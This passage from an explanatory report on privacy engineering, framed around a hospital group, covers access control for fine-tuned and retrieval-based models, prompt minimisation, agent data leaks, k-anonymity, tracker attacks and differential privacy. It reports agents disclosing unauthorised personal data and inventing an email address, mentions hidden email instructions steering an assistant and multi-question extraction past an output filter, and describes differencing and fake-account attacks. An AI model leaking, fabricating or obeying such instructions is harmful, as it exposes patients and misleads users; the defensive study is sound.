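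## Limiting what a deployed model is given

Access control lists on files don't carry over to a model trained on those files. Suppose the hospital group fine-tunes a language model, meaning it continues training an existing model on a smaller set of documents. The documents are ward protocols, discharge letters, invoices and personnel files, each with its own permitted readers. The trained parameters don't record which document shaped them, so a receptionist who can't open the personnel files can question a model trained on them.

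According to *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025), an organisation's access controls can "completely break down" in this way. The model can leak a document's contents without reciting it. If 300 personnel files reflect the same confidential pay scale, the model can describe the scale in its own words.

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a 2025 Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues explain why the usual defences fall short. An output filter can recognise a social security number by its format, but it can't tell whether an answer about pay came from files the asker isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy normally limits the influence of one record, but the pay scale appears in all 300 files. In the simplest form of differential privacy, an ε of 1 for one file becomes an ε of 300 for the whole set, which gives almost no protection.

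### Separate models for separate readers

Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document it was trained on. Users then can't learn anything from the model that they couldn't have looked up. It is hard to choose documents and readers so that the model is still useful.

Suppose the hospital group has 1,000 ward protocols that all staff may read, 3,000 discharge letters for doctors and nurses, 500 invoices for billing staff and 200 files for the personnel office. The method works as follows:

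1. Treat each distinct access list as a possible group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add any other staff who may also read all of those documents.
4. Multiply the number of staff groups by the number of documents, and choose the largest result.

| Users of the model | Documents it can train on | Staff groups × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All four staff groups | 1,000 | 4,000 |
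| Doctors and nurses | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Billing staff | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Personnel office | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The method picks the model for doctors and nurses. Everyone else needs a general model or a smaller one of their own. This shortcut doesn't always find the best combination, but it suits organisations where a few access lists govern most documents. Microsoft uses an initial version in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

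The rule works better when access is set by department than by patient. If each doctor may read only their own patients' letters, hardly any two letters have the same readers, so no useful set of letters satisfies the rule. Permissions also change after training. If the group later restricts a letter, every doctor who loses access to that letter should also lose access to the model until the group retrains it without the letter. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and mistaken access lists to future work.

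Adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a shared base model, reduce the resources needed for separate models. *AC-LoRA* keeps one adapter for each dataset with its own permissions, and selects adapters by the question and the asker's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls splitting the base model itself impractical, because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general abilities without damaging the model.

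### Retrieval that checks the asker's permissions

The alternative is to leave the documents out of training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The documents keep their access lists, so the system can apply those lists to every question.

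Suppose a nurse on Ward 4 asks why a patient stopped taking warfarin. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, specify this order for handling the question:

1. The system establishes who is asking from the nurse's login.
2. It searches for relevant documents but returns only their identifiers.
3. A fixed program, which they call the gate, checks each document's label against the nurse's role. If the document is about a patient, the gate also checks that the nurse is assigned to that patient.
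4. The system fetches the text of the documents that pass.
5. It adds that text to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

The access check doesn't use the question's text, so rewording the question can't widen the nurse's access, and the model can't disclose a letter it never received.

Many systems search first and check permissions later, which the documentation of OpenFGA, a permissions tool, describes as the most common approach. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which fetching passages before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. But checking after the search can work if the check finishes before the model receives anything. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), 82% of 100,000 prompts contained forbidden items when retrieval had no permission checks; with checks before or after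 ranking, none did.

An access check in application code is also easier to get wrong than one in the database. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated realistic bugs in application code, and forbidden material leaked in 0.2% of 1,000 queries. Nothing leaked when the database filtered the rows. At a 0.2% leak rate, a hospital whose staff asked 5,000 questions a day would have about ten leaks a day.

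Checking permissions after the search can also lose useful answers. If the 20 closest passages are all forbidden, the nurse gets nothing, even if the 21st would have answered the question. The system can fetch more passages, but this takes longer. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) discusses the opposite approach of building a separate index for every combination of roles, which makes searches efficient but stores many copies of the same data.

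### Leaks that remain after the check

A permission check enforces the access list, including its mistakes. If someone has left a folder of personnel files open to all staff, few people may have found it, but an assistant will search it for anyone who asks a relevant question. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Microsoft Copilot let customers' staff read HR documents and chief executives' emails. The hospital group should therefore look for over-shared folders before it connects an assistant to them.

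Permissions can also be out of date. An index that copies them once a night may let a nurse who has changed wards read the old ward's files until the next copy. Assistants with a long-term memory have a similar problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether such systems acted on revoked facts, such as a patient's withdrawn permission for a daughter to receive updates. The systems took unsafe actions in 43.1% of cases. An instruction to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which facts were outdated. With revoked records filtered out of the memory store, the systems took no unsafe actions in 1,620 cases.

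An attacker who obtains the embeddings can recover the approximate content of the text they were made from, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate permissions for the database that holds them. Deleting a document may leave its embedding in the index, and an attacker can still recover approximate text from it until the operator rebuilds the index.

When other people will see the answer, checking the asker's permissions isn't enough. If a doctor asks an assistant to draft a reply to an outside supplier, the doctor is allowed to read the patient's file but the supplier isn't. An outsider can also hide instructions in an email to steer what the assistant looks up. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check every recipient's permissions before any text reaches the model. If any recipient lacks permission, the system would ask for the doctor's consent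 or leave the text out.

Filtering a model's answers protects data less well than limiting what the model is given. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed short runs of words matching documents that users were not allowed to quote. It stopped all copying of 20 tokens or more, but an attacker who asked three questions, each based on the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

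An access check can cause harm even when it works correctly. If a nurse's AI assistant can't read a psychiatric note that explains why a patient's warfarin was stopped, it may give an answer that looks complete but is wrong. The system could tell the nurse that it withheld something, but that would reveal that a restricted note exists.

### Removing details from prompts

People also type personal data into prompts, and often send it to an outside provider. Staab and colleagues count this among the points where data in use can be exposed. Prompt minimisation means removing or generalising personal details before the text leaves the organisation.

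Suppose a doctor asks a provider's model to turn these notes into a letter: "Margaret Hale, 67, fell on 3 March at the library where she works." Before the notes are sent, a program on the hospital's own computer can replace the name with a placeholder, shorten "at the library where she works" to "at work", and keep the age. When the letter comes back, the program puts the name back in.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much detail a prompt can lose before the answer gets worse. They first tried removing and generalising each detail on its own, and kept it unchanged if both made the answer worse. They then gave all the other details the strongest protection that had passed this test, and relaxed these protections one at a time until the answer was good enough. For open-ended requests from real chatbot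 users, another model judged whether the new answer was as good as the original.

| Model that answered | Details removed | Details generalised | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

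More capable models generally coped better with missing details. On multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, GPT-5 needed only about 1% of the details to be left unchanged. However, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row, so the questions were easy for the models.

The search can't protect the doctor's prompt directly, because it needs the model's answer to the full prompt to judge each shortened one. But its results show what a good filter could achieve. When the researchers asked models to choose in one step which details to remove, most kept too much, and they tended to generalise details they could have deleted.

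Removing details also hid them better than generalising them. Two other models, given only the shortened text, correctly guessed 2.7% to 7.7% of the removed details and 5.6% to 14.9% of the generalised ones, depending on the dataset. A colleague who had also heard about the fall might guess more.

### What agents read and pass on

An AI agent chooses which files to open and what to type into a website, so nobody can limit all of its inputs beforehand. The Irish regulator's recent statement concerned companies training on messages that agents had read. Agents can also disclose personal data while doing the job the user gave them.

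*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the programming platform GitLab. Each agent received an instruction and a made-up chat, email or note that contained both relevant and irrelevant private facts. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code, and the chat also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. A second model checked whether the agent typed any of the irrelevant private facts. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that explained data minimisation and gave worked examples.

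| Agent's model | Tasks with a leak | With the privacy prompt | Tasks completed | With the privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

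The prompt reduced leaks for every model, but it also somewhat reduced the number of tasks completed. Leak rates may be low partly because an agent that gets stuck before posting anything can't leak. Most leaks came from free text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each fact was acceptable, but the answers were a poor guide to behaviour. The researchers concluded that such questions make models look more careful than they are. This was true of GPT-4o mini, which said sharing was unacceptable 89% of the time but leaked in 46% of tasks. The Llama models looked less careful than they were, approving sharing in 18% to 25% of cases but leaking in 12%.

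Newer models also disclose data without authorisation when a form asks for something the user hasn't supplied. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.4 on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The user gave the agent a short summary with one required field missing, but the agent could also access fuller records. The website described its optional fields as helpful but contained no hidden instructions. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure across models and agent programs was about 37%.

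The missing field was the main cause, and supplying it cut disclosure by more than half. On the medical form, GPT 5.4 opened 16.7% of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 58.3% when it was not. When a job application lacked an email address, three models made one up instead of searching for it. In the travel task, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they could attend more to the optional fields.

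Under Cheong and colleagues' strict standard, any optional field that an agent filled in counted as unauthorised. Some users would be happy for an agent to give an emergency contact, but the contact has not agreed to it. On the medical form, agents gave relatives' details in almost every completed task, even when the website didn't encourage it.

Agents given written rules about which sources to use and which fields to leave blank still disclosed unauthorised data in 77% of the tasks they completed, and they completed only 30% of tasks. A separate check of each field just before submission removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the completion rate further. The check depends on a definition of what the task requires. The researchers had written this in advance for four kinds of form, but an agent on the open web would meet forms that nobody has classified. For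 the hospital group, a safer starting point is to give an agent that books follow-up appointments access to the calendar but not to the medical files.

### Contextual integrity

Even when an agent needs a fact for its task, it may be wrong for the agent to pass that fact on. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow of information by five parts: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared. A cardiologist may send a patient's test results to the patient's family doctor, in confidence, for treatment. Sending them to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine, even though the patient, sender and results are the same.

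To apply the theory, someone has to supply the norm that a flow is compared with. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, limits who may see a record but doesn't specify which nurse on a ward should see it. People also disagree about privacy. When Zhou and colleagues asked five or more people which of two versions of a prompt was more private, fewer than 80% agreed in over half of the cases.

Models are not a reliable source of norms either. Thornton and colleagues asked six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two configurations, to label 105 synthetic clinic documents with their sensitivity and permitted readers. The gate then used these labels to decide 2,520 possible requests. The models matched the human label for sensitivity on 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the full list of permitted readers on only 23% to 80%. Depending on the configuration, the gate wrongly released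 between 9 and 64 documents and wrongly withheld between 26 and 100.

One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreement. That doesn't explain why between 13 and 124 access decisions changed when the researchers repeated the same labelling request five times. Taking a majority vote of the five didn't reliably help. On 214 information flows from HIPAA court cases, the most accurate model matched the court-based label 87.8% of the time, but it approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

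The text of a document can show that it concerns HIV treatment, but not which staff the hospital has cleared to read it. Thornton and colleagues therefore want an accountable person to decide who may read each document, with models at most drafting descriptions of the content. They haven't yet tested this arrangement. Their gate also depends on an accurate record of which staff are caring for which patients, and the Nottingham trust did not have one.

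## Minimum aggregation sizes

Access controls determine who may read a record, but they don't limit what people can infer from published figures, as Sweeney pointed out in *k-Anonymity* (2002). A minimum aggregation size removes the most revealing figures, such as a count of one psychiatric patient in the hospital group's weekly report. If the group sets the minimum at 10, it publishes the count for each ward with 10 or more patients and a star for each ward with fewer.

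### The same rule for individual records

k-anonymity extends the rule from counts to tables with one row per person. The publisher first picks out the fields that an outsider could find elsewhere, such as age, sex and postcode, which together form a quasi-identifier. The table is k-anonymous if every combination of their values that occurs in it occurs in at least k rows. Anyone who counts the rows for a combination therefore gets k or more, so a 10-anonymous table of patients meets a minimum aggregation size of 10 for those fields.

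Sweeney's main example shows how a minimum group size can prevent re-identification. A Massachusetts agency had released medical data, without names, on about 135,000 state employees and their families. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those three, Weld himself, had his postcode. The medical data contained the same three fields, so Sweeney could identify his records. If the agency had coarsened the fields until at least 10 people shared each combination, her search would have matched at least 10 people.

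### How organisations choose the number

The minimum size is a matter of judgement, and organisations have chosen very different ones. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) sets out the rule for researchers who use records from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes that the agency CMS runs. NHS Digital's *Disclosure control methodology for Hospital Episode Statistics* gives the rule its analysts adopted for England's hospital figures in September 2018. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* covers a service in which advertisers query data about people who saw their adverts, and Instacart's *Privacy protection* covers the grocery delivery company's analytics service.

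| Operator | Figures | Smallest group shown |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | Patients, admissions, procedures | 11 |
| NHS Digital | Hospital counts below national level | 8, with counts rounded to the nearest 5 |
| Google | Clicks and conversions (such as purchases) only | About 10 people |
| Google | Other advertising data, with random noise | About 20 people |
| Google | Other advertising data, with exact answers | About 50 people |
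| Instacart | Most analyses | 100 people |

The difference comes partly from how much freedom the reader has. NHS Digital's analysts design most of its tables, whereas Google's advertisers write their own queries and can try one after another. Population size matters too. A lone patient is much harder to recognise in a whole country than on a ward, so NHS Digital applies no minimum to national totals, although it restricts some diagnoses and procedures.

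The minimum group size can also depend on how sensitive the information is. Anthropic publishes statistics about people's chats with its Claude models, using a system called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude groups the chats and describes each group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) compares two cases in which an outsider has narrowed a group down to 20 real people. If they like swimming, the harm is small, but if they asked for advice on ending a relationship, it is much greater. CMS uses the same minimum size for every diagnosis and procedure, which is easier to apply but gives a broken wrist the same protection as HIV.

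### What small groups lose

ResDAC's example is a table of 2,690 patients who had a certain procedure, six of them aged 85 or over. A researcher can publish it by merging those six with the 94 patients aged 80 to 84. The merged table no longer shows how often the oldest patients had the procedure.

Minimum sizes most affect groups that are already hard to study. In the hospital group, an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of patients accounts for about 100 readmissions, an average of five for each of the 20 wards. A minimum of 10 would hide the counts for most wards, so outsiders couldn't see whether any of them was sending these patients home too early.

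Organisations can suppress fewer counts by publishing less often or combining wards. For example, a quarterly count can meet a minimum that a weekly one fails. However, publishing less often delays the figures, and combining wards removes the detail about each one.

### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose the hospital group replaces its weekly table with an online tool that answers any question about patient numbers, as long as the answer is at least 10. Someone asks how many patients on ward 4 have alcohol dependence, and the tool returns 14. The same person then asks how many of those 14 came in before Tuesday, and it returns 13. Both answers meet the minimum. But if the ward admitted only one patient on Tuesday and nobody since, that patient has alcohol dependence. If the second answer had also been 14, the questioner would have learned that Tuesday's patient doesn't have the diagnosis.

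This is a differencing attack. Denning, Denning and Schwartz described its classic form, the tracker, in *The Tracker* (1979). Their example was an invented college with 12 employees and a database that refused questions about fewer than two people or more than 10. Without the upper limit, anyone could ask for the total of all salaries, then for the total without one person, and subtract.

Dodd is the college's only female computer science professor, so the database won't reveal the total salary of female computer science professors. But a questioner can ask for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and of all women who aren't computer science professors, which is $75,000. Both questions are allowed because the groups contain five and four people, and the $15,000 difference is Dodd's salary. Denning and colleagues credit this subtraction of totals to J. Palme. Jan Schlörer's tracker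 used only counts of people, so a questioner using it would have had to guess one salary after another until a count confirmed Dodd's.

Both methods need a new pair of groups for every target. The general tracker, which Denning and colleagues introduced themselves, uses one group for everybody:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

Here q is the total for a group, C is the group too small to ask about, and T is the tracker. If T is "men", the totals for "men or Dodd" and "women or Dodd" are $119,000 and $90,000. Their sum includes Dodd's salary twice and everyone else's once, so subtracting the college's whole salary bill of $194,000 leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000. If the database does not return the whole bill, the questioner can add the totals for men and women to get it.

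If a database holds n people and the minimum group size is k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people can serve as a tracker. The hospital group has 20,000 patients, so with a minimum of 10, almost any group would work. Even a minimum of 1,000, which would leave hardly any useful statistics, would allow any group of between 2,000 and 18,000 patients. Schlörer also found that 10 or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. An attacker who knows 10 facts about someone would need to try at most 1,024 combinations of them to find a suitable pair of groups, if one exists.

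A higher minimum is therefore a poor defence against differencing. A better one is for the system to keep track of the answers it has already given. *Secure Databases* (1979) noted that ordinary access controls don't do this. Google's system can compare the people behind each new result with those behind earlier results and drop rows that overlap too much. According to Google's *Difference checks*, running the same query repeatedly gives the system more history to check against, and changes in the underlying data can also trigger a violation. Honest analysts therefore lose rows for reasons they can't see. Google now calls these checks a legacy option and warns of "unpredictable data redaction". If a system keeps a separate history for each analyst, two analysts can defeat it by asking one question each and sharing the answers.

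Google also gives each piece of data an access budget, which limits how many times queries may use it. This prevents long series of queries, but the attack on ward 4 took only two.

Another approach is to stop questioners from controlling who is in a group. Dorothy Denning proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the people who match the question, so that two answers no longer differ by exactly one person. This makes errors larger for small groups. Google now prefers to add random noise to the answers, which allows a lower minimum group size and, according to Google's *Noise injection*, makes the difference checks unnecessary.

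### Groups in which everyone is alike

A large group protects its members only if they differ on the fact that should stay private. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues) gives the example of a hospital table with 12 patients that is 4-anonymous on postcode, age and nationality. Alice saw an ambulance collect her neighbour Bob, who is 31. All four patients in the table who match his age band and area have cancer, so Alice can tell that Bob has it without knowing which row is his.

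Chance alone produces groups whose members all share the same private value. Machanavajjhala and colleagues considered 60,000 records in groups of five, with a private field that takes one of three equally likely values. On average, all five people share a value in one group out of 81, which exposes the private values of about 740 people. The researchers note that real data might not divide into so many groups.

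Zeros in tables of counts cause the same problem. With a minimum of 10, a star replaces the count for the lone psychiatric patient at the hospital group's smallest site, but the site's other wards still show zeros, which both CMS and NHS Digital allow. Because a star means at least one patient, a colleague can still tell which ward the patient was on. The same would be true if there were 12 psychiatric patients and the table showed the count. Hiding the zeros as well would prevent this. The UK government's *Data quality and disclosure control for hospital-based tooth extraction data* hides them, although its stated reason is that some treatment goes unrecorded.

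The countermeasure for tables of records is ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain diverse private values. The publisher must know in advance which fields are private, and a reader with background knowledge can rule out some values. If a group contains only viral infections and heart disease, a reader who knows that heart disease is very unlikely for a certain patient can conclude that the patient had an infection. A group can also meet the requirement when its values differ only in name, such as two medicines that both treat HIV.

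### Recovering a hidden figure by elimination

Readers can sometimes work out a hidden figure from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, but readers can infer that it contains the one remaining conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone identify a person or a small group. That rule is reasonable for 100 strangers drawn from a very large number of users, but it would be a poor one for a ward of 30 where staff and visitors know one another.

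ResDAC's table of 2,690 patients has the same weakness. If the researcher hides only the count for people aged 85 or over, a reader can subtract the sum of the other rows, 2,684, from the total and find that the missing count is six. CMS therefore forbids publishing anything from which a reader could derive a count of 1 to 10. The usual solution is complementary suppression, or hiding a second figure. If the researcher also hides the count of 94 for patients aged 80 to 84, readers can work out only that the two counts add up to 100.

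This withholds a harmless figure, and it is easy to get wrong because the figure that reveals the small count may be in another table. In another ResDAC example, one table shows that a study included 200 white patients with diabetes, and another shows that 4% of them had stage III tumours, so readers can work out that there were eight. NHS Digital used to check for such combinations by hand, but stopped because the work was slow, error-prone and inconsistent.

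Rounding replaced it. Suppose a hospital has 5 men and 12 women with a condition. NHS Digital publishes a star in place of the number of men, 10 for the women and 15 for the total. The total could be anything from 13 to 17 and the number of women anything from 8 to 12, so subtracting one from the other reveals nothing more about the men than the star does. A program can apply this rule to each table without checking the others.

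Rounding badly distorts percentages for small groups. Eight patients out of 27 is 30%, and 12 out of 23 is 52%, but rounded to the nearest 5, both become 10 out of 25, or 40%. NHS Digital's analysts therefore publish a percentage only when the rounded group has at least 400 people, which keeps the error within one percentage point. Rounded rows may also not add up to their rounded totals.

Rounding does not reliably stop differencing either. On ward 4, the answers of 14 and 13 would both become 15, and the questioner would learn nothing. But true counts of 13 and 12 would become 15 and 10, and someone who knows that only one patient separates the two groups could conclude that this patient has the condition. The same happens at one count in every five, and a questioner who can add other patients to both groups can keep shifting the counts until they round differently.

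### Groups padded with fake accounts

A minimum also depends on the other members of the group being real people whom the attacker knows nothing about. Suppose an analytics service reports on any group of at least 50 accounts, and an advertiser wants to know whether one person clicked on an advert for debt advice. The advertiser opens 49 accounts, never clicks on the advert from them, and requests a report on those accounts plus the target's. If the service reports one click, it came from the target. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) adapts this attack to Anthropic's system by planting chats that end up in the same group as the target's.

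Real members of a group can do the same by pooling what they know, just as two colluding hospitals can work out the third's count from a secure total.

Raising the minimum makes the attack harder, since a minimum of 1,000 requires 999 fake accounts. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, although its immediate reason was that outside testers recognised a popular open-source project from one group's description. But accounts are often cheap to open, and every increase removes more genuine small groups from the results.

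A second defence is to count people instead of records. At the hospital group, a minimum of 10 admissions wouldn't protect a patient who accounted for all 10. Google's minimum of 20 applies to users, so it would filter out an advertising campaign that reached 18 people, even if they saw the adverts 45 times. Google also ignores events that have no valid user ID, but a valid ID doesn't prove that it belongs to a separate person. Checking phone numbers or identity documents would help, but the organisation would then have to collect more personal data to protect the data it already has. Hospital staff meet their patients, so an outsider can't easily invent 49 of them.

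Anthropic also makes the attack harder by analysing a random sample of conversations and announcing the dates it covered only afterwards. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what questions the researchers would ask, and most of the planted conversations would probably not be sampled. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker could gain. That judgement depends on sampling from a very large volume of chats, so a hospital group with 20,000 patients couldn't rely on it.

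### When the publisher fixes the statistics in advance

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep every individual's data secret while giving exact answers about any group a questioner chooses. The hospital group's weekly table avoids this problem because readers can't choose the groups. They can't ask who came in before Tuesday, so they can't build a tracker. Before releasing the table, the hospital group can also merge the smallest wards and check that no total reveals a hidden number. The check has to cover every patient, because under the EDPB's draft guidelines a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it.

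The group must compare each table with the ones it has already published. Sweeney shows how two 2-anonymous versions of the same medical records can expose a patient. One gives the year of birth and a shortened postcode, and the other gives the decade of birth and the full postcode. A reader who matches rows by medical problem gets both the year and the full postcode, and for some patients that combination is unique. Sweeney recommends building each new release from the previous one, so that no field becomes more precise.

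A simpler remedy for weekly tables is to count new admissions rather than the patients in bed on a given day. Each admission belongs to only one week, so subtracting one week's count from another's reveals nothing about an individual. Most patients in bed would appear in two consecutive tables, so counting them would bring back the differencing problem.

One-off requests can undo this work, because a journalist may ask for the same figures broken down by date or diagnosis. NHS Digital applies its rounding rule to media queries, freedom of information requests and parliamentary questions as well as to its regular publications. The hospital group would need to do the same, and to refuse requests for figures that differ from a published table by only a few patients.

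Under these conditions a minimum of 10 works well. It keeps lone patients out of the public table, leaves the larger counts exact, and is simple enough for ward managers to apply and patients to understand. But it sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, and it protects only against people who see nothing but the table. Staab and colleagues point out that privacy methods for published data generally require trusting someone with the full records first.

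## Differential privacy and its relation to data minimisation

Unlike a minimum aggregation size, differential privacy sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk. The publisher makes each result partly random, so that a reader can learn only a limited amount about whether a particular person's data was used. The limit holds even if the reader already knows everything about every other patient.

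### The definition

A mechanism M is a program that takes a dataset and returns an output that depends partly on chance. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance, δ. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

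Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data, and then reads the result. When δ is zero, the last column shows the maximum probability the colleague can then assign to the patient being in the data.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

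The US standards agency NIST published a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) and completed the guidance in 2025. The draft reports a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20. Experiments show that values near 20 don't always protect people in practice, though the result depends heavily on the situation.

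The value of δ should be far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Otherwise, a program could publish the whole file of one patient chosen at random from the hospital group's 20,000 and still meet the definition, with an ε of zero and a δ of 1 in 20,000.

### A count with noise

One patient can change the count of patients on a ward by at most 1. To hide that difference, the program adds noise from the Laplace distribution, in which values near zero are the most likely and the likelihood falls by a factor of e for every step of 1/ε away from zero. At ε = 1, each step is one patient. If the program publishes 22, the noise was 2 if the ward had 20 patients and 3 if it had 19. Noise of 2 is e times as likely as noise of 3, which is the largest ratio the definition allows at ε = 1.

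| | Ward of 20 | Ward of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 patient (5%) | 1 patient (0.5%) |
| Range that holds 95% of published counts | 17 to 23 | 197 to 203 |

The noise is the same size on both wards, so it is ten times as large relative to the count on the smaller one. On the psychiatric ward, which has one patient, the published figure would usually be between −2 and 4. This hides the patient but makes the figure useless, much as replacing it with a star would.

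### Adding up repeated releases

Suppose the hospital group uses ε = 0.2 for each weekly table, which raises the average error to five patients. Under basic composition, which adds up the ε of each release, a patient who appears in all of 50 weekly tables has a total ε of 50 × 0.2 = 10, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Privacy loss adds up across releases because repeated counts reveal more about the patients. If a long-stay ward has the same patients all year, a reader can average the 50 published counts, which reduces the typical error (standard deviation) from about seven patients to about one.

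Basic composition assumes the worst case. Variants of the definition that permit a small δ give tighter totals and allow Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the group's 50 tables would have a total ε of about 5.8 at a δ of one in a million.

Changing the table to count new admissions helps much more, because a patient who comes in once then affects only one table and has a total privacy loss of 0.2. If the group also counts at most four admissions a year per patient, no patient's total exceeds 0.8.

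With differential privacy, the publisher sets a limit on total privacy loss in advance, called the privacy budget, and stops publishing when it is used up. An online tool that answers any question must therefore eventually refuse all new ones. Tables protected only by a minimum size have no such limit, so someone has to compare each new table with all the old ones.

### Releasing the names of groups

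The table can list every ward because ward names are public, but it can't safely list every reason that doctors type for an admission. If only one patient came in after a hang-gliding accident, publishing the phrase "hang-gliding accident" reveals that patient's admission, however much noise is added to the count beside it.

The remedy is to add noise to each group's count and publish the name only if the noisy count reaches a threshold T. Consider a group that exists only because of one person. Without that person its name can never appear. With that person, it appears if 1 plus the noise reaches T, and the probability that Laplace noise reaches T − 1 is ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

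T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

For ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold T is about 14. A group of 10 people then has a 0.8% chance of appearing, and a group of 20 almost always appears. An attacker who fills a group with 13 fake accounts gains little, because the noise hides whether the target is the fourteenth member.

The formula assumes that each person is in only one group. If each person can be in three groups, the noise must be three times as large, and the threshold T rises to about 44. A weekly list at ε = 0.2, with one group per person, would need a threshold of about 67.

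Google's Provably Private Insights system uses a language model to label transcripts from people's devices, then releases labels. Slides published in 2026 by the computing association USENIX give an ε of 1 per user for discovering the labels. In the slides' example, the labels are "reminder", "business meeting" and "alien encounter", and the system releases only some of them.

### Training with clipped and noised gradients

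A model's parameters are also a published result, and training calculates them in thousands of small steps. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. For the readmission model, each step would go as follows:

1. Choose a random batch. Each patient has the same chance of selection, say 1%, so a batch has about 200 of the 20,000 patients.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each patient in the batch.
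3. Clip each gradient. If its length, treating it as an arrow, is more than a limit C, shrink it to C and keep its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise to the total for each parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the parameters as in ordinary training.
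6. Add the step's privacy cost to the running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

Clipping ensures that no patient can change the total by more than C, just as one patient can change a count by at most 1. It most reduces what the model learns from patients it predicts badly, because their gradients tend to be the longest. A straightforward implementation is also slow. Cummings and colleagues explain that graphics processors gain their speed by averaging gradients over many examples at once, but DP-SGD must clip each example's gradient before averaging.

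When a model is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee covers everything anyone calculates from it, including through attacks nobody has invented yet. This assumes the program implements the mathematics correctly, which engineers have to check separately.

### Where the two principles pull apart

Suppose the hospital group wants to publish the share of its patients who have fallen at home, with an average error from noise of no more than half a percentage point. The noise in a count is about 1/ε, so the noise in a share of n people is about 1/(εn). The number of people the group needs is therefore:

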